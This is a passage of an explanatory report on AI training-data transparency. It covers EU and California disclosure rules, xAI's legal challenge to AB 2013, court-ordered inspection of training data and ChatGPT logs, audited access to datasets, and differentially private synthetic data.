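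The EU's template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It leaves out the exact mix of sources and how developers select and filter them, which the Commission regards as commercially sensitive. Licensed data needs little description because the rightsholders already know their own contracts. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but won't check whether a particular book was in the dataset.

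The novelist from the first section might learn more through a voluntary part of the scheme. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they collected protected works from a particular website. She could ask about her own site or her publisher's, but this wouldn't help if the developer collected her novel from a pirate site she had never heard of.

Developers have had to publish a training-content summary with each new model since 2 August 2025, and have until 2 August 2027 to publish them for older models, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data portal. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, and some developers seem to have waited. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but version 1 of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026.

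Like the summaries the Dublin group reviewed, OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names no crawled websites. It lists only categories, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". When asked whether it has commercial licences with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of yes or no, and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to unpublished archives. OpenAI may justify omitting the websites by pointing to the Commission's notice, which allows a "summarised narrative form", but a footnote states that the template requires domain names.

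OpenAI discloses even less in California than in Europe. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words and names no dataset, crawler or website. The European summary for GPT-6 Astra runs to seven pages and names Common Crawl, OpenAI's own crawler and three earlier models that generated training text. In California OpenAI reports that it started collecting data in about 2018, but the European summary dates its crawled material from about March 2013. OpenAI was founded more than two years after that date, so some of the pages presumably came from someone else's crawl.

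AB 2013 leaves room for brief disclosures. An earlier draft required a "description of each dataset", according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. Legislators changed this to a "high-level summary", partly because a detailed list might let competitors work out which data a developer had chosen. The firm nevertheless argues that summarizing all the datasets together may defeat the law's purpose. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law never defines "high-level" and contains no provision on trade secrets.

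The law may also reach much smaller companies than OpenAI. Goodwin (2026), another law firm, warns businesses that materially modify someone else's model to check whether the law covers them. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification. The law firm with the drafting assistant might therefore have to publish a description of its contracts, though not the contracts themselves, if it opened the assistant to the public in California.

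### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, Elon Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it published a brief disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would reveal them, and asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused.

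xAI claimed, among other things, that the law takes its property without compensation. This claim has some legal basis, since the US Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. But xAI had to identify a secret, and its complaint mostly discussed AI companies in general. According to PPC Land (2026), it never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but criticised xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). xAI could try again with specifics, since courts can keep such details sealed.

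Its free speech claim came closer to succeeding. A law that makes a company publish information compels it to speak, and whether the law survives often depends on how strictly a court reviews it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law, and it rarely wins. Under the intermediate test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without demanding more than necessary. The most lenient standard, the *Zauderer* test, is named after a 1985 case and applies to factual and uncontroversial disclosures. Most laws survive it.

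Bernal chose the intermediate test. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. He did not apply *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court has used only for laws against misleading advertising. Bernal said it strained credulity for xAI to argue that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from facts about its training data. He also thought it was too early to decide whether California was demanding more than it needed. xAI therefore had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but to get the law suspended, it had to show that it was likely to win.

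xAI also called the law too vague to follow, partly because it doesn't define "dataset". Bernal noted that the company had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The proceedings before Bernal are on hold, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend it for now.

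In its latest brief, xAI argues that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. This objection would be serious if California demanded a list of datasets, but it is much less convincing against summaries like OpenAI's, from which a competitor would learn almost nothing. California hasn't said publicly how much detail would be enough, so the dispute is partly hypothetical.

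If the court applied strict scrutiny, a broad ruling could also endanger laws that make developers publish safety plans, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief for a relaxed standard for laws that give the public accurate information about products. On 9 November, in a separate case, the Ninth Circuit blocked California's rules on reporting climate risks and emissions from companies' suppliers and customers, but let the state require reports of companies' direct emissions, as The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains. The Ninth Circuit could likewise let California require disclosure on some of AB 2013's 12 topics and block the rest.

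### Inspecting training data in a lawsuit

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose training data records that a summary would leave out. In the US, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, and a judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees it and what they may do with it.

In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect its training data at its San Francisco office. The lawyers had to sign confidentiality agreements, leave their phones outside and use a secured computer without internet access. In the case brought by The New York Times and other newspapers, OpenAI instead provided virtual machines on its own systems, so the newspapers depended on OpenAI to preserve their work. Their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered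 much of the material, but without the file names and folders that made it usable. It denied destroying evidence and blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested. The newspapers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate.

Lawyers who find a client's book while inspecting training data for a lawsuit can use that fact in court, but a protective order usually stops them from telling other authors what else they saw. These inspections therefore help people who can afford to sue, while the data stays secret from everyone else.

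### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other newspapers also wanted to know what ChatGPT had told its users, and first sought 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million and estimated that anonymising them would take about 12 weeks, according to The Decoder (2025). The sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024. It excluded business, education and API customers, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports.

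OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work, but on 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample.

In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the newspapers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to their claims about ChatGPT's answers. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. The company said it should not have to expose millions of private conversations to find them.

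Wang thought that the other conversations mattered too. According to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, they could help to test OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence, and to estimate damages. For example, it may help OpenAI if ordinary users rarely ask for news articles. A search by OpenAI might also have missed answers that copied an article without naming the newspaper, and the other side could not have checked.

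Users had two main protections. OpenAI had to remove identifying details before turning over the chat logs, and the protective order restricted access, with some material for lawyers' eyes only. Law360 reported that Wang wrote that OpenAI had not shown why the order and its "exhaustive de-identification" were inadequate. In December, she refused to reconsider. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He rejected both the privacy objection and OpenAI's proposal to run the search itself. The ruling covers 16 consolidated copyright lawsuits, according to the National Law Review (2026).

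The AOL and Netflix cases suggest that the restrictions on access protect users more than the anonymisation does. Suppose that 5% of the conversations contained details that could identify someone, and that OpenAI's software caught 99% of them. About 10,000 people would still be identifiable. The New York Times, whose reporters identified Thelma Arnold from AOL's data, could presumably identify some of them, but its lawyers would be breaking a court order if they tried, and a judge could punish them. The people who downloaded AOL's file were under no such order. The order can't protect users if the conversations are stolen, though, and each additional copy makes theft more likely.

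### Audited access and searchable datasets

An independent auditor could examine training data under confidentiality rules and publish only conclusions. This would inform many people, while lawyers now inspect the data for one client at a time. Under a similar EU arrangement for social media, researchers approved under the Digital Services Act have been able to request unpublished data from very large platforms since October 2025. The EU's AI Act gives researchers no comparable right to see training data, but it lets the European Commission demand documents from developers and appoint independent experts to evaluate their models.

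In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches several trillion tokens of training data within seconds for passages that match a model's answer. A commercial developer could build the same kind of index and keep the text hidden. A novelist could then submit a few chapters, and an auditor would tell her whether they were in the dataset and how many times. This would be far more reliable than inferring it from the model's behaviour.

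If anyone could use such a service, membership inference would be effortless. The company with an old acquisition agreement could submit it and learn whose client had signed it. The auditor would therefore have to check that people had a right to ask about the text they submitted, which is easy for a published novel but harder for a contract with several parties.

An auditor also has to know that it is searching the right data, because a developer could leave out an embarrassing collection by mistake or on purpose. Giving auditors the model's weights, as the Harvard group proposes, could help them test whether the model was trained on text missing from the supplied dataset. It also matters who chooses and pays the auditors, because those who depend on developers for their fees would have reasons not to search thoroughly.

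### Synthetic data with a privacy guarantee

Synthetic data is artificial data that imitates real records. A hospital might publish invented discharge letters so that researchers can develop software without seeing a patient's file. Synthetic data can still expose real records, because the model that generates the letters can reproduce a real one it has memorized. Theresa Stadler and colleagues tested several methods in 2022 and found that synthetic data either failed to stop attacks that revealed who was in the original data or lost much of its usefulness.

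Differential privacy can supply the missing guarantee. For example, a data owner can fine-tune a model with differential privacy and publish text the model generates, which the same guarantee covers.

Another method, called Private Evolution, needs no training at all. Researchers led by Zinan Lin at Microsoft introduced it for images in 2023, and others extended it to text a year later. The law firm could use it to make a set of contracts that it could share:

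1. It asks a hosted model for 1,000 invented contracts and reveals nothing about its own.
2. On its own computers, software compares each of the 20,000 real contracts with the invented ones and gives one vote to the closest.
3. The software adds random noise to each vote total and keeps the invented contracts with the highest totals.
4. The firm asks the hosted model for variations on those, and repeats the process until the invented contracts resemble the real ones.

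The real contracts stay in-house, and each one can change only one total, by one vote. If the noise is typically about ten votes either way, nobody can reliably tell whether a particular contract took part, while an invented contract with 400 votes will easily survive. Each round at this noise level has a privacy loss (epsilon) of about 0.5, with a delta of 1 in 100,000, and the losses add up over several rounds.

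The noise also removes rare details. The payment formula from one acquisition would get at most one vote and disappear, which protects the client but makes the data useless for studying unusual deals. As with private fine-tuning, a guarantee that covers each contract separately does little to hide a client with 300 contracts. A rival could also still learn the firm's general drafting style.

A developer could give researchers useful synthetic data in the style of its training corpus, but a novelist could not learn from it whether the developer had used her books.
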